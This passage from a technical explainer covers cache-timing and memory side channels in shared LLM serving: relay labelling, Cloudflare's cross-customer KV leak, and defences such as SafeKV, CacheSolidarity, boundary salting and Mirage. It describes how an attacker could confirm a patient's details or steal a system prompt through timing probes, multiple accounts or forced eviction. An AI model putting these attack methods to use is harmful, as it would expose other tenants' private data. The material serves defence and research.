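| What the relay sends to the provider | Can the second customer hit the clinic's entry? |
|---|---|
| one account, no customer label | yes |
| one account, a label chosen by the customer | yes, by copying the clinic's label |
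| one account, a label derived from the verified customer | no, if the provider enforces the label |
| a separate organisation or workspace for each customer | no |
| a derived label, but a backup route that omits it | yes, if both requests take the backup route |

Sun and colleagues tested the first three arrangements with NewAPI and OpenAI. Customer B hit A's entry in all three trials without a label and all three with a copied label. When the relay derived the label from the customer's account with a secret key, B hit in none of the three trials, while A still hit every time. The samples are small, but the results were consistent within each arrangement, and only the label changed between them.

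If the vendor serves all its clinics through one relay account, a label based on that account would separate the vendor from the relay's other customers, but the clinics would still share a cache. The vendor must therefore also pass an identifier for each clinic to the relay, and the relay must combine it with the vendor's verified identity to make it unique.

Each further step can lose the label. In Sun and colleagues' tests, LiteLLM's chat route dropped it, so even two honest customers with different labels shared a cache. Sub2API kept customers' caches separate on its route for Grok models but not on its general OpenAI route. With two gateways in a row, the second could overwrite the identity the first supplied, so customers again shared a cache.

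Retries and backup routes need the same label, and a relay that can't supply it should return an error. The researchers tested this in configurations that gave each customer a separate credential. When they made customer B's credential fail, B's requests failed too and never used A's. Such configurations are easy to get wrong. The researchers' first attempt in MetaAPI included a broad rule that bypassed the intended restriction.

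The clinic may not be able to tell any of this from the product description. For example, DigitalOcean's *How to Use Prompt Caching in Serverless Inference* explains how customers can choose a retention period for OpenAI models, but does not state whether those customers share an OpenAI organisation. A clinic buying through a reseller should ask which provider account its requests use and what identifies the clinic within that account. It can also run the four-request test with two accounts at the reseller.

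### Cloudflare's exposure of other customers' text

In autumn 2026, Cloudflare disclosed a more direct leak, in which 155 replies between 27 August and 9 September contained text from other customers' requests. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) summarises the company's account. Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the problem through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme.

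Cloudflare ran prefill and decoding on separate groups of processors. The prefill machines computed the keys and values for a prompt and copied them into the memory of the decoding machines, which wrote the reply. As is usual in such engines, new data simply overwrote old data, and the machines didn't clear their memory between requests. The leak happened in five steps:

1. A customer sent a prompt of more than 681,280 tokens. Cloudflare had set the model to accept 1,048,576, but the prefill machines had cache space for only 681,280.
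2. SGLang rejected the prompt internally and replaced it with a placeholder of one token, but the request continued.
3. The prefill machine processed the placeholder and wrote one page of memory.
4. The decoding machine read all the pages reserved for the request, including those that still held keys and values from earlier requests.
5. The model treated these leftovers as part of its prompt and wrote a fluent reply that included other customers' text.

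If each page held 64 tokens, a prompt of that length would need more than 10,600 pages, and the prefill machine had filled only one. The stored numbers represent the text the model has processed, so the model can reproduce that text even though the numbers themselves aren't readable.

In a timing leak, by contrast, the engine works as intended and a quick reply only confirms a guess. At Cloudflare, recipients received text they had never seen, without guessing or measuring delays, though they couldn't choose whose text it was. Cloudflare found no sign of deliberate exploitation, and the affected requests looked like ordinary use of long prompts.

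Separate cache keys alone would not have prevented this. A salt determines which stored entries a request can match. The decoding machine read the leftover pages because they were in the memory set aside for the request, without looking for a match. The clinic's keys and values could have been in those pages whatever salt it had used. Even a service with no prompt cache could have this fault, since every running request needs memory for its keys and values.

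Preventing it requires control over the memory itself. An engine can clear pages before it reuses them, or refuse to read any page that the current request hasn't filled. Giving each tenant separate machines would confine leftover data to that tenant. SGLang also has an option that compares a checksum of the data before and after the transfer, but it is off by default because it adds work, and it doesn't yet support every type of model.

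Cloudflare knew about the gap between the two limits before launch, but assumed SGLang would return an error for prompts that were too long. Its tests checked status codes and speed, but not the content of the replies. Another SGLang user reported the bug on 6 July, seven weeks before the leak began, but described it as nonsense output, and nobody seems to have realised it might leak other people's data.

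SGLang's developers have since described a related group of faults. If a customer cancels a request while the prefill machine is still sending data, the late data can end up in memory now assigned to someone else's request. These faults affect default configurations since early 2025, but only where prefill and decoding run on separate servers. Cornelißen reports that Cloudflare recommends version 0.5.22 or later, and that operators should recheck the cache's capacity against the permitted prompt length after every change to the model or hardware layout.

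## What separate caches cost, and ways to share only part of the cache

When each tenant has its own cache, a service loses only the hits that one tenant would have had on another's entries. The clinic's conversations still reuse their own history, and its preamble still hits from the second request onwards. The loss is small for a tenant that sends many requests with the same opening, but large for a service with many users who each send a few requests that all begin the same way.

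### The cost of a first request

Suppose a vendor serves a hundred clinics with the same 2,119-token preamble, the length in Addagada's measurements. In a shared cache, a request from any clinic keeps the preamble ready for all of them. With separate caches, the engine has to compute a copy for each clinic, which takes 116.8 milliseconds longer than a hit, and compute it again after each eviction. If a clinic sends n requests for every time the engine computes its preamble, then

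average added delay = 116.8 ms / n

Over 100 requests, the added wait averages about 1.2 milliseconds per request, which nobody would notice. But a clinic that sends requests so rarely that the engine evicts the preamble between them waits 149.6 milliseconds each time instead of 32.8.

The copies also take up memory. A hundred copies of a 2,000-token preamble fill 200,000 tokens of cache. That is 16% of the cache space Shewale and colleagues found alongside a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100. But alongside their 32-billion-parameter model, 39 copies would fill the cache. The engine would then evict preambles more often, so n would fall and the average delay would rise.

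### How much reuse crosses tenants

Gu and colleagues expect per-user caches to keep many of the benefits of global sharing, because different users are unlikely to send prompts with long matching openings. They argue this without measuring it.

*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured reuse in three public collections of prompts, and only one fits that expectation.

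| Collection | Reuse within a user's requests | Reuse between users |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 7.1% | 25.5% |
| Multiturn Chat | 31.5% | 9.5% |
| Prompt Multitasks | 0% | 63.1% |

These rates are rough evidence. The study's labels sometimes refer to users and sometimes to sessions, so some of the reuse "between users" may come from one person's separate conversations. Pennas and colleagues cite the same study for nearly the reverse, 9–60% within users and up to 30% between them, so the figures may have changed between versions of the study.

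Measurements of the cost vary just as widely.

| Workload | Model size | Effect of separate caches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users repeat their own prompts and share no openings | 13 billion | almost none | Pennas and colleagues |
| Users repeat only one another's prompts | 13 billion | hit rate falls to zero | Pennas and colleagues |
| Overlap between users | 13 billion | TTFT 2.3–8.9% longer | Chu and colleagues |
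| Overlap between users | 70 billion | TTFT 8.3–38.9% longer | Chu and colleagues |
| Public prompts from 500 users, 1 request per second | 14 billion | median TTFT 44–46% longer | Yan and Zhang |
| 64 tenants with one shared opening, 8 requests per second | 8 billion | TTFT 88 ms instead of 86 | Yan and Zhang |
| 64 tenants with one shared opening, 16 requests per second | 8 billion | TTFT 1,858 ms instead of 542 | Yan and Zhang |

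The increase of 44–46% comes from conditions in which isolation causes long delays. With 500 users and one request per second in total, the average user sends a request about every eight minutes and gets little use from a private cache. The server also handled one request at a time and was close to its limit, so extra computing for one user delayed everyone in the queue. Isolation adds much less delay when the server has spare capacity. In the last two rows, which have the same tenants and the same opening, it added two milliseconds at half the load and more than a second at the full load.

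Yan and Zhang also measured throughput on the 8-billion-parameter model, with up to 16 requests running at once. With separate caches, the server levelled off near 14 requests per second. When they offered it 24, a server that kept the cache shared handled about 1.6 times as many. Their formula for the gap is

capacity with sharing / capacity with separate caches = 1 + h × p / w

Here w is the average processor work per request when the cache is shared, p is the work of computing the common opening, and h is the share of requests that lose a cache hit on that opening. A ratio of 1.6 means h × p is 0.6 of w. Yan and Zhang seem to have calculated this value from the measured ratio, so the experiment illustrates the formula but doesn't test it.

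For a busy clinic, h is roughly 1/n. If recomputing the preamble takes as much work as the rest of a request, the ratio is 1.01 when one request in 100 has to recompute it, and 2 when every request comes from a new user with an empty cache. Gu and colleagues' view therefore suits a provider whose customers write their own prompts and use them heavily. Yan and Zhang's results apply to a public application that puts the same long instructions before questions from thousands of occasional users and gives each user a separate cache.

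Three designs share some cache entries and isolate others to recover part of the loss. Each uses a different method to determine which entries to share.

### SafeKV: sharing text that looks harmless

Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, marks every new entry as private and shares it only after a check finds nothing sensitive in the text. There are up to three checks:

1. Fixed rules look for patterns such as phone numbers and for words on the operator's blacklist. This takes about 0.1 milliseconds.
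2. A small language model with a billion parameters looks for personal details that the rules miss, such as an email address spelled out in words. This takes 113 to 125 milliseconds.
3. If the small model is unsure, the service's main model reads the text again together with the recent conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests get this far.

The checks run in the background, so a slow one delays sharing an entry but not the reply. Each node in the cache tree records its creator and whether it is private. A lookup stops when it reaches a private node that somebody else created. In the clinic's case, the preamble would become available to every customer and the line about Maria Lopez would stay private.

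A sensitive entry leaks if all the checks miss it. Chu and colleagues write this probability as

P(leak) = α_1 × α_2 × α_3

where each α is the share of sensitive entries that a check misses among those that the earlier checks also missed. The formula is too optimistic, because the third check runs only when the second is unsure. If the small model is confidently wrong, the text becomes shareable without a third reading.

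The rules alone classified 37–39% of test texts correctly, and the small model about 97%. On longer prompts, where the context determines what is sensitive, the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50%. Adding DeepSeek-R1 as the third check raised accuracy on these prompts above 90%.

In Chu and colleagues' attack tests, the attacker could not reliably tell cache hits from misses in more than 94% of probing periods. The system's original code is not public, so Pennas and colleagues built their own version and found that it missed the secrets in 3.05% of prompts. It failed to detect indirect clues, such as someone mentioning that they work in the city's only bakery or collect insulin every week. A clinic's prompts are likely to contain many such remarks.

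The checks also look mainly for personal data. If the vendor's preamble contained confidential business rules but no names or numbers, SafeKV would probably share it unless the operator had blacklisted some of its words.

As a second defence, SafeKV divides the number of different users who hit each shared entry by the number of hits, and makes the entry private again if the ratio is unusual. Chu and colleagues describe the trigger in two opposite ways. In the design section, an entry previously used by only one user becomes suspicious when the ratio rises above a threshold. In the security analysis, it becomes suspicious when the ratio stays below one, because repeated probing adds hits faster than users.

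In their test, which used five-second windows, the attacker could no longer distinguish hits from misses once the safeguard triggered. But the safeguard reacts only to hits that have already happened. Wrong guesses about Maria Lopez never hit her entry, and a single correct guess gives the attacker the answer before the ratio changes.

In Chu and colleagues' tests, SafeKV recovered much of the speed lost to separate caches. In multi-turn chats, separate caches lengthened the time to first token by 50% with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 118% with DeepSeek-R1. SafeKV cut these increases to 12% and 34%. It also processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches did.

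Pennas and colleagues saw a smaller benefit from their version. The small model took 2.6 seconds on average, partly because it ran on the same processor as the main model and had to write out a structured report. Some entries may have left the cache before the check approved them for sharing. Results were much better with a 70-billion-parameter main model and a separate processor for the checks.

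SafeKV is barely faster than complete isolation when the text that many people legitimately share contains personal details. In Yan and Zhang's test with 64 tenants and 16 requests per second, where the shared opening was sensitive, the time to first token was 1,777 milliseconds with SafeKV and 1,858 with complete isolation.

### CacheSolidarity: isolating text after others reuse it

Pennas and colleagues' own system, CacheSolidarity, records which user created each entry and does not examine the text. When a request reuses another user's entries, the system flags the last entry the two prompts share. After that, a request that reaches the flagged entry can continue only into entries that its sender created.

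The table below applies the rule to the clinic's short prompt, with four tokens per block. Blocks 0 and 1 hold the preamble, block 2 holds the name, and block 3 holds the condition.

| Request | Blocks reused | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic asks about Maria Lopez and asthma | none | the clinic owns all four blocks |
| Second customer tries Maria Keller | 0 and 1 | the system flags block 1 |
| Second customer tries Maria Lopez | 0 and 1 | block 2 belongs to the clinic, so the engine recomputes the rest |
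| Clinic asks about Maria Lopez again | 0 to 3 | the owner gets a full hit |

The second customer's correct guess takes as long as the wrong guess before it. But if they had guessed Maria Lopez first, all four blocks would have hit the cache, because nothing had been flagged yet.

Pennas and colleagues prove that an attacker learns nothing about other users' entries except through this successful first try or when the secret is in the first block, which has no earlier entry to flag. Closing either gap completely would turn the system into ordinary per-user isolation.

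They estimated how often the two cases occur in four public collections of prompts, with a general language model making the guesses.

| Collection | Secret guessed on the first try | Secret in the first block |
|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.51% | 0.12% |
| ShareGPT | 2.63% | 1.35% |
| OASST1 | 3.80% | 1.08% |
| UltraChat | 5.03% | 0.01% |

On average, the two cases add up to 3.9% of prompts, leaving 96.1% protected, about the same as their version of SafeKV. But the first-try rates apply to an attacker who knows nothing about the victim. Someone who saw Maria Lopez enter the clinic starts with a much better guess and needs only one try to confirm it.

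Ordinary traffic can close this gap before an attack. If a hundred clinics use the same preamble, the system flags the end of the preamble when the second clinic sends its first request. It then protects every clinic's patient lines, even from an attacker's first guess. A template that only one tenant uses lacks this protection, because the attacker may be the first outsider to send it.

A flag also disappears when its entry leaves the cache, so an attacker who can force the preamble out gets another first try after the clinic resends its prompt.

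An optional part of the system turns isolation off when cache hits and misses take such similar times that an attacker could not tell them apart. It estimates how similar the times are from the request rate and average prompt length, using measurements made in advance on the same hardware. The operator sets a threshold for how much the distributions of hit and miss times must overlap before isolation turns off. In one ten-minute test, attacks no longer succeeded at thresholds above about 60%. Pennas and colleagues recommend thresholds of 80–100% for medical and legal applications, and 20–40% where speed matters most.

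The lower thresholds look risky because Sun and Xiao's attack counts processing steps and does not depend on the probe's own delay. On a moderately busy server, hit and miss times could overlap enough to switch the defence off while that attack still worked. Isolation stays on at a threshold of 100%.

In the five workloads that Pennas and colleagues constructed, CacheSolidarity's performance was on average within 5–10% of a fully shared cache. Compared with separate caches, it reused up to 70% more of the cache and cut delays by up to 30%. The rule adds 0.007 milliseconds per request. Most of the remaining loss comes from recomputing harmless text. If two users' prompts share an opening and then diverge, the system has to recompute the continuation for a third user whose prompt continues the same way as the first.

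For operators who need absolute security, Pennas and colleagues recommend full isolation over both their own system and SafeKV.

### Boundary salting: sharing only the common preamble

A salt in the first block changes every key in the chain, including those of a preamble that everybody knows. Addagada proposes adding it later, at the first block where tenants' prompts diverge. If that is block k, the keys are

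h_j = H(h_(j−1), tokens of block j) for j < k

h_k = H(salt, h_(k−1), tokens of block k)

h_j = H(h_(j−1), tokens of block j) for j > k

All tenants get the same keys for the blocks before k. From block k onwards, the chain carries the salt forward, so each tenant's keys differ. In the four-block example, k would be 2. The second customer could still hit "You assist the staff of a clinic." but would miss on the line with the patient's name, even if they guessed it exactly.

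Addagada estimates the speed for a 2,000-token preamble followed by 119 private tokens. The engine reuses the 125 blocks of the preamble and computes the other eight:

time to first token = 32.8 + 149.6 × 119 / 2,119 = 41.2 ms

The full benefit of caching is the difference between 149.6 milliseconds for a miss and 32.8 for a hit on everything. The share that remains is

(149.6 − 41.2) / (149.6 − 32.8) = 108.4 / 116.8 = 92.8%

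The arithmetic is correct both here and in the second example, where a 1,500-token preamble keeps 62.6%. Both results are extrapolations from the two measured times, and Addagada leaves testing the design to future work. The formula gives slightly low results because it scales the whole 149.6 milliseconds with the number of uncached tokens, although part of that time is fixed and already included in the 32.8 milliseconds. Scaling only the 116.8 milliseconds that caching can save gives 94.4% and 70.8%.

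The comparison with a fully shared cache is also for an unusual case, because the last 119 tokens hit only if somebody has already sent the same private text. When the clinic asks about a new patient, a fully shared cache has to compute those tokens too, so boundary salting adds no delay. Its advantage over a salt in the first block is also limited. Boundary salting speeds up each tenant's first request and saves the memory that extra copies of the preamble would take up, but once the clinic has its own copy, its next request takes about 41 milliseconds under either method.

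The shared part of the cache has to end where one of the engine's blocks ends. If the preamble ended at token 2,005, its last five tokens would share a 16-token block with the first 11 private ones, and the salt would have to cover that whole block. Starting the salt one block later would let the second customer test guesses about the start of the patient's line.

A tenant that set its boundary too late would expose only its own text. The second customer could not reach the clinic's private blocks by choosing a later boundary, because the clinic stored them under salted keys.

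Engines do not yet support this. vLLM's option salts the first block, and operators would need a second setting for the position. The per-message salts in dr75's original proposal could have served much the same purpose.

### When the preamble is the secret

Addagada argues that leaving the preamble unsalted gives an attacker no information. Every tenant's prompt begins with the same blocks, so every probe hits them, and an attacker can't use the hits to tell tenants apart. This is true if everyone who can probe the cache already knows the preamble, and if the fact that others are using it is not sensitive.

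Boundary salting fails when the shared preamble is secret. In the same study, Addagada describes recovering a shared preamble as prompt theft, since preambles often contain a company's policies and software tool definitions. Song and colleagues' attack on system prompts had the same aim. Boundary salting would leave the confidential preamble in the unsalted part of the cache, where an outsider could confirm a suspected version or, if the blocks were small enough, search for it token by token. Source code at the start of a coding assistant's prompts would be exposed in the same way.

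Even when a preamble is public, a second customer who gets a cache hit on it learns that someone else has used it recently. If thousands of people use the application, the second customer can't tell which of them it was, but if the clinic is the only other user, it must have been the clinic. Sharing also has little benefit in that case, because no other tenant needs the preamble.

One of Addagada's suggestions is to have a scanner set the boundary at the first block with personal data, but any name the scanner missed would then end up in the shared part. A confidential preamble that contained no personal data would also be shared. A boundary that the operator sets by policy avoids both problems.

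### Declaring public text and ordering the prompt

An operator often knows which text is public without analysing it, because the operator wrote it. Chu and colleagues compared SafeKV with a cache that shares one fixed system prompt and isolates everything users add. With a common prompt of about 8,192 tokens, this cache was slightly faster than SafeKV, and it needs no classifier that could mistake a secret for public text.

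The order of text in a prompt determines how much of the cache tenants can share. Matching stops at the first difference between prompts, so public text has to come first and private text last.

| Order | Text | Who can reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the vendor's published instructions | all the vendor's clinics |
| 2 | the clinic's own rules and opening hours | the clinic |
| 3 | the patient's line and the question | the clinic, or a smaller group of its staff |

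A small difference near the start of a prompt can prevent cache sharing. With a preamble of 2,119 tokens and blocks of 16, Addagada calculates that a difference at token 1,990 still leaves 124 blocks to reuse, while one at token 5 leaves none. If the vendor starts every prompt with the exact time, the clinic can never reuse even its own cached preamble. Moving the time to the end restores the reuse.

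The same effect lets a string in the prompt serve the purpose of a salt. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* advises developers to put unique session identifiers early in the prompt, but the engine must then recompute the preamble for each new session. An identifier for each tenant requires less recomputation because all the clinic's sessions can still share one cached copy.

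The prompt order that gives the most reuse also exposes the most if tenants share the whole cache. Moving the clinic's name from the first line to just before the patient's line would speed up requests across the vendor's customers, but it would also remove whatever protection the name gave. An operator should separate the tenants' caches before reordering prompts to save money.

If the engine supports a boundary, the server can set it using a list of approved texts. It compares the start of each prompt with the list, shares the full blocks that lie within an approved text, and salts everything after them. If somebody adds a sentence about one clinic to the standard instructions, the altered part no longer matches the list and stays private. If a prompt doesn't start with an approved text, the server salts it from the first block, so forgetting to approve a public text slows some requests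 but reveals nothing.

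## Keeping the cache shared and hiding hits

An operator can also keep the cache shared and try to hide the hits. The engine still reuses the clinic's entries for everybody, but the service disguises its replies so that the second customer can't tell whether a guess matched. Mirage, by Yan and Zhang, is the most developed defence of this kind. It delays replies only after a user has tried more than one continuation of the same sensitive text. Simpler measures either leave a usable signal or slow everyone down.

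### Noise, larger matching units and rate limits

A service can add a random delay to every reply, but an attacker can reduce its effect by averaging several readings. By the earlier formula, n ≈ 21.6 × (σ/Δ)², delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds would raise the number of samples needed to detect a 16-token block from about 1,040 to 17,700 per group. One sample per group would still be enough to detect the 2,119-token preamble. Delays spread evenly between 0 and 69 milliseconds have this standard deviation and would add 35 milliseconds to the average reply, roughly doubling the wait for a hit on the preamble.

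Noise protects the line about Maria Lopez better. Each guess puts the guessed text in the cache, so the attacker can't take thousands of clean readings of it. But noise doesn't protect long documents, where a single reading is enough.

Addagada tested noise of 20 milliseconds in the simulation where hits take 5 milliseconds and misses take 50. The success rate of the attack that compares patterns of reply times fell from 100% to 0.3% according to the study's table, or 0.5% according to its text. This drop depends on the simulation's definition of success, which is a correlation of at least 0.85 between the attacker's pattern and the victim's. This much noise keeps the expected correlation below about 0.75, even if it affects only one of the patterns. A cutoff halfway between 5 and 50 milliseconds would still correctly classify 87% of single readings as hits or misses.

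In the same simulation, the attack that fills in form fields kept its 100% success rate when noise was added. Noise could not have affected it, because the simulation lets the attacker read directly whether a text is in the cache. The real attack, by Zheng and colleagues, relies on reply times.

Song and colleagues suggest sharing cached text only in units of at least k tokens, such as two, three or four. An attacker searching for unknown text then has to guess k tokens at once, and with a vocabulary of 152,000, even two tokens have 23 billion combinations. However, a hit on a larger unit also saves k times as much computing, so by the same formula the attacker needs only 1/k² as many samples to recognise a hit. Song and colleagues accept that attacks would remain accurate but take more queries. An attacker who already has a complete guess can still confirm it with a single request.

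Rate limits slow an attacker in a similar way. If an entry lasts T minutes and the service allows r requests per minute, one account can test at most r × T guesses. At ten requests per minute and a lifetime of five minutes, that is 50 guesses, which is far too few to recover free text but more than enough to test ten likely conditions for Maria Lopez. A much stricter limit would block ordinary customers, since a busy clinic may send ten requests per minute.

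### Delaying every hit

A more thorough measure delays every hit until it takes as long as a miss. Gu and colleagues point out that the provider would still save processing time, but users would lose the benefit of caching. In a test by Yan and Zhang with an 8-billion-parameter model, delaying every sensitive request raised the wait for a normal user from 149 to 417 milliseconds.

Delaying every hit also slows a tenant's hits on its own text. With each new message, the clinic would wait as though the engine had recomputed the whole conversation.

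### How Mirage counts guesses

Mirage is based on the observation that an attacker who is searching for a secret has to try many different continuations of the same text. For the clinic, that text might be the preamble up to "Patient:". Yan and Zhang call it the metered prefix. For each user, Mirage keeps a score for each metered prefix and updates it with every request:

new score = γ^t × old score + ω × φ

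Here t is the number of seconds since the last request, and γ is 0.995, so the score shrinks by half a percent per second. The weight ω is 1 for sensitive text and 0 for public text. The last factor, φ, is 1 if the user has not sent this continuation before and 0 if it is an exact repeat. Mirage also caps the score so nobody can lock a prefix indefinitely by flooding it with requests.

If the score after the update is above a threshold, normally 1, Mirage delays the reply. Suppose the second customer sends a guess every ten seconds (ignoring the cap):

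| Time | Guess | Score | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Maria Keller | 1.00 | normal |
| 10 s | Maria Lopez | 1.95 | delayed |
| 20 s | Maria Rossi | 2.86 | delayed |
| 30 s | Maria Lopez again | 2.72 | delayed |

The second customer gets one timing reading without an added delay, and uses it on a wrong guess, Keller. Mirage counts wrong guesses as well as right ones, so an attacker can't keep guessing without penalty until something matches. Mirage stores the scores outside the graphics processor, so clearing the cache doesn't reset them.

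When a user stops sending requests, the score falls from 2 to the threshold of 1 in

ln(1/2) / ln(0.995) ≈ 138 seconds

This ends the delays for text the user has already sent, but it doesn't give them another free guess, because a new continuation adds 1 to the remaining score. With a threshold of exactly 1, the old score would have to fall to zero before the user got another free guess. Yan and Zhang say the setting allows one free guess per decay period of several minutes, which would fit a slightly higher threshold. At 1.1, for example, a score of 2 would first have to fall to 0.1, which takes about ten minutes.

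An operator also has to decide which text is sensitive. The prototype searches for names, medical terms, account numbers and similar patterns, but Yan and Zhang recommend treating everything on a private service as sensitive except known public templates. This also covers secrets that a word list would miss. It adds less overhead than it might seem, because Mirage only monitors a user's sensitive requests, without intervening, until the user exceeds the threshold.

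### How Mirage disguises a reply

Once a user exceeds the threshold, Mirage delays their replies to prompts with that prefix until a target time based on recent misses. It fits a line, a + bL, to those misses to estimate how long a miss takes for a prompt of L tokens. It then adds enough to cover all but the slowest 3% of them, a 20% safety margin, and a random delay of up to 10 milliseconds.

The target applies to both hits and misses. If the target is 418 milliseconds, a hit ready after 150 and a miss ready after 350 are both sent after 418. Only a reply that takes longer than the target is sent as soon as it is ready. Because the line is fitted continuously, the target rises when the server is busy and falls when it is quiet.

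Mirage has to delay every token of the reply by the same amount, because the engine keeps generating tokens while the first is held back. If the service delayed only the first token, the next few would arrive with it in a burst, which would reveal the delay. In the example, every token of the hit arrives 268 milliseconds late, so the gaps between tokens don't change.

Delaying each reply doesn't necessarily hide the order in which the server processed a batch of guesses, and PromptPeek and OptiLeak use that order as their signal. Mirage therefore groups delayed replies to prompts with the same prefix, including replies to different accounts. It waits until no more have arrived for a short time, then releases each after a separate random delay, so they come out in random order but never before their individual target times. An attacker can avoid the grouping by spacing out the guesses, but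 then loses the batch order that the attack relies on.

All of this happens at the gateway, so the engine keeps using the cache at full speed. The decision takes about 6.4 microseconds per request, and tracking 10,000 sensitive prefixes takes about 35 megabytes of ordinary memory.

### The minimum number of probes

Yan and Zhang support the counting method with a bound from information theory. They measure the attacker's uncertainty about the secret as its entropy H, in bits. A secret with n equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ n. If one probe reveals at most C bits, k probes reveal at most k × C, so an attacker who wants to identify the secret with almost no risk of error needs

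k ≥ H / C

With 500 possible names and 500 possible conditions, H is log₂ 250,000, or about 17.9 bits. If each probe shows only whether the text was in the cache, C is at most 1 bit, so the attacker needs at least 18 probes. A precise reply time can reveal more than one bit, because it also shows how much of the prompt matched. Yan and Zhang therefore keep the number of free guesses small.

The bound is a minimum, and real attacks usually need far more guesses. When an attacker tries one name out of 500, a miss is almost certain and reveals very little. Finding the name and then the condition by trial takes about 500 guesses on average.

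Once the delays begin, each probe reveals only what the disguise fails to hide. Yan and Zhang estimate this at 0.06 bits or less. If the free guess reveals one bit, the minimum becomes

k ≥ 1 + (17.9 − 1) / 0.06 ≈ 283

The 0.06 comes from one particular statistical test, and a better test would raise it, so 283 is not a guaranteed minimum. The design itself also leaks some information. About 3% of misses may take longer than the target, and hits rarely do, so an unusually slow reply is still evidence of a miss.

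### Attack success and speed

Yan and Zhang ran three published attacks against Mirage on the same models they had used to test separate caches. The attack on one hidden token succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases, compared with up to 92.4% without a defence. The attack based on the order of replies never succeeded. The attack on a patient's name and condition succeeded in 0.4% of cases with each of the two larger models.

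Yan and Zhang describe that last result as no better than chance, but 0.4% is two prompts out of 500, far more than random guessing would produce. With separate caches, the same attack never succeeded. This small difference suggests that Mirage leaves a little of the signal in place.

Yan and Zhang also trained classifiers to distinguish hits from misses while the delays were active. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random hit as more likely to be a hit than a random miss, so guessing gives 0.5.

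| What the classifier saw | Model size | No defence | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 first-token times per guess | 1.8 billion | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Gaps between tokens | 8 billion | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Whole reply | 8 billion | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Gaps between tokens | 14 billion | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Whole reply | 14 billion | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The often-quoted AUC of 0.53 for first-token times is therefore not the worst case. The estimate of 0.06 bits is calculated from it as 2 × 0.53 − 1. For an AUC of 0.63, the same formula gives 0.26 bits, and the minimum number of probes in the example drops from 283 to about 66. Some of these scores may be partly due to chance, because Yan and Zhang report 1 − AUC whenever the AUC is below 0.5, so even a useless classifier tends to score slightly above 0.5.

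The high scores without a defence show that the gaps between tokens also reveal hits. A service that padded only the time to the first token would have to deal with those gaps too.

Delaying hits to match slower misses adds more delay than matching a typical miss, but it hides hits better. When Yan and Zhang drew each target from the full range of recent misses, the average delay fell from 35 to 10 milliseconds, but the AUC rose to 0.67. The attacker's wrong guesses were slower than a typical recent miss, so some disguised hits still came back too soon.

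Mirage adds almost no delay for users who stay below the threshold. The table gives the median time to first token for a sensitive request with the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Defence | Normal first request | Same request during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 ms | 151 ms |
| Mirage | 150 ms | 418 ms |
| Delay on every sensitive request | 417 ms | 416 ms |

Mirage also preserves the server's capacity, because the engine never recomputes text it already holds. In the test with 64 tenants and one sensitive opening, the wait at 16 requests per second was 611 milliseconds with Mirage, 542 without a defence and 1,858 with separate caches. At eight requests per second, the wait was 91 milliseconds with Mirage and 88 with separate caches. Mirage's speed advantage therefore depends on the server being close to its limit. All these tests ran on single A40 processors with models of up to 14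 billion parameters.

### Mirage for semantic caches

A semantic cache has no exact continuations to count, so Yan and Zhang count topics instead. A question counts as a new topic unless its cosine similarity to one the system has already recorded is at least 0.80. When someone asks about too many topics in a short time, Mirage delays hits until they look like misses. Rephrasing a question hardly affects the count. In the test data, the similarity between paraphrases of one question averaged 0.835, while the similarity between an attacker's questions about different topics averaged 0.445.

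With this defence, an attacker correctly judged whether somebody had asked about a medical topic in 47% to 54% of trials, no better than guessing, compared with 99.2% without it. With ten candidate topics, the attacker's success rate fell from at least 96% to between 4% and 13%, and guessing would be right 10% of the time. The test used real embeddings but simulated reply times.

The threshold for topics is four, so a single question about Maria Lopez and asthma would probably not be delayed. A delay also can't hide the content of the reply, which on a hit is the answer the model wrote for the clinic.

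Song and colleagues propose removing private details from questions before the cache compares them, which added about 4% overhead in preliminary tests. This would stop the second customer from testing for a particular name, but questions about two different patients would look the same. The cache might return one patient's answer for the other unless it removed private details from the answers too.

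### When one free guess is enough

Mirage is designed to defend against attackers who have to try many guesses. Somebody who saw Maria Lopez enter the clinic and suspects asthma needs to test only one, and Mirage does not delay the first guess. If one timing measurement is clear enough, the attacker learns whether the guess was right before Mirage adds any delay.

Yan and Zhang reply that one free guess succeeds only as often as the attacker's best guess would have been right anyway. If the clinic has asked about one of ten equally likely conditions, the guess succeeds 10% of the time. They are right about the success rate, but they leave out that the attacker gains a way to check the guess.

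Yan and Zhang also give a rule for choosing the number of free guesses, G. If the operator accepts a probability α that a free guess finds the secret, and the secret has n equally likely values, then G should be at most α × n, rounded down. For α = 1%, the rule gives:

| Secret | Equally likely values | Free guesses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Name and condition | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| Condition | 500 | 5 |
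| Condition, from a short list | 10 | 0 |
| Whether a known patient has asthma | 2 | 0 |

By their own rule, the default of one free guess is too generous when a secret has fewer than 100 likely values. The rule also covers only fully correct guesses, so allowing 2,500 free guesses for a name and condition would be dangerous if the attacker could find the name first and then the condition.

Yan and Zhang offer a Mirage setting with no free guesses for operators who need it. But this setting delays every sensitive request, so normal users again wait 417 milliseconds.

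### Several accounts

An attacker with ten paid accounts may get ten free guesses, enough to test all ten likely conditions. Yan and Zhang put all traffic without a verified identity into a single pool with one score, so opening new anonymous connections doesn't help. But each verified user has a separate score, and someone who pays for ten accounts may count as ten verified users. Yan and Zhang say the system can still stop attacks spread over several accounts, but they don't explain how it would link accounts verified separately.

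A single score for all users would close this gap, but many honest users would then look like one attacker. In a test of this setting, Mirage delayed 93% of ordinary requests, raising their time to first token from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Yan and Zhang consider this acceptable because separate caches would make users wait about as long. With a score for each user, Mirage delayed no ordinary requests, but that result comes from a simulation.

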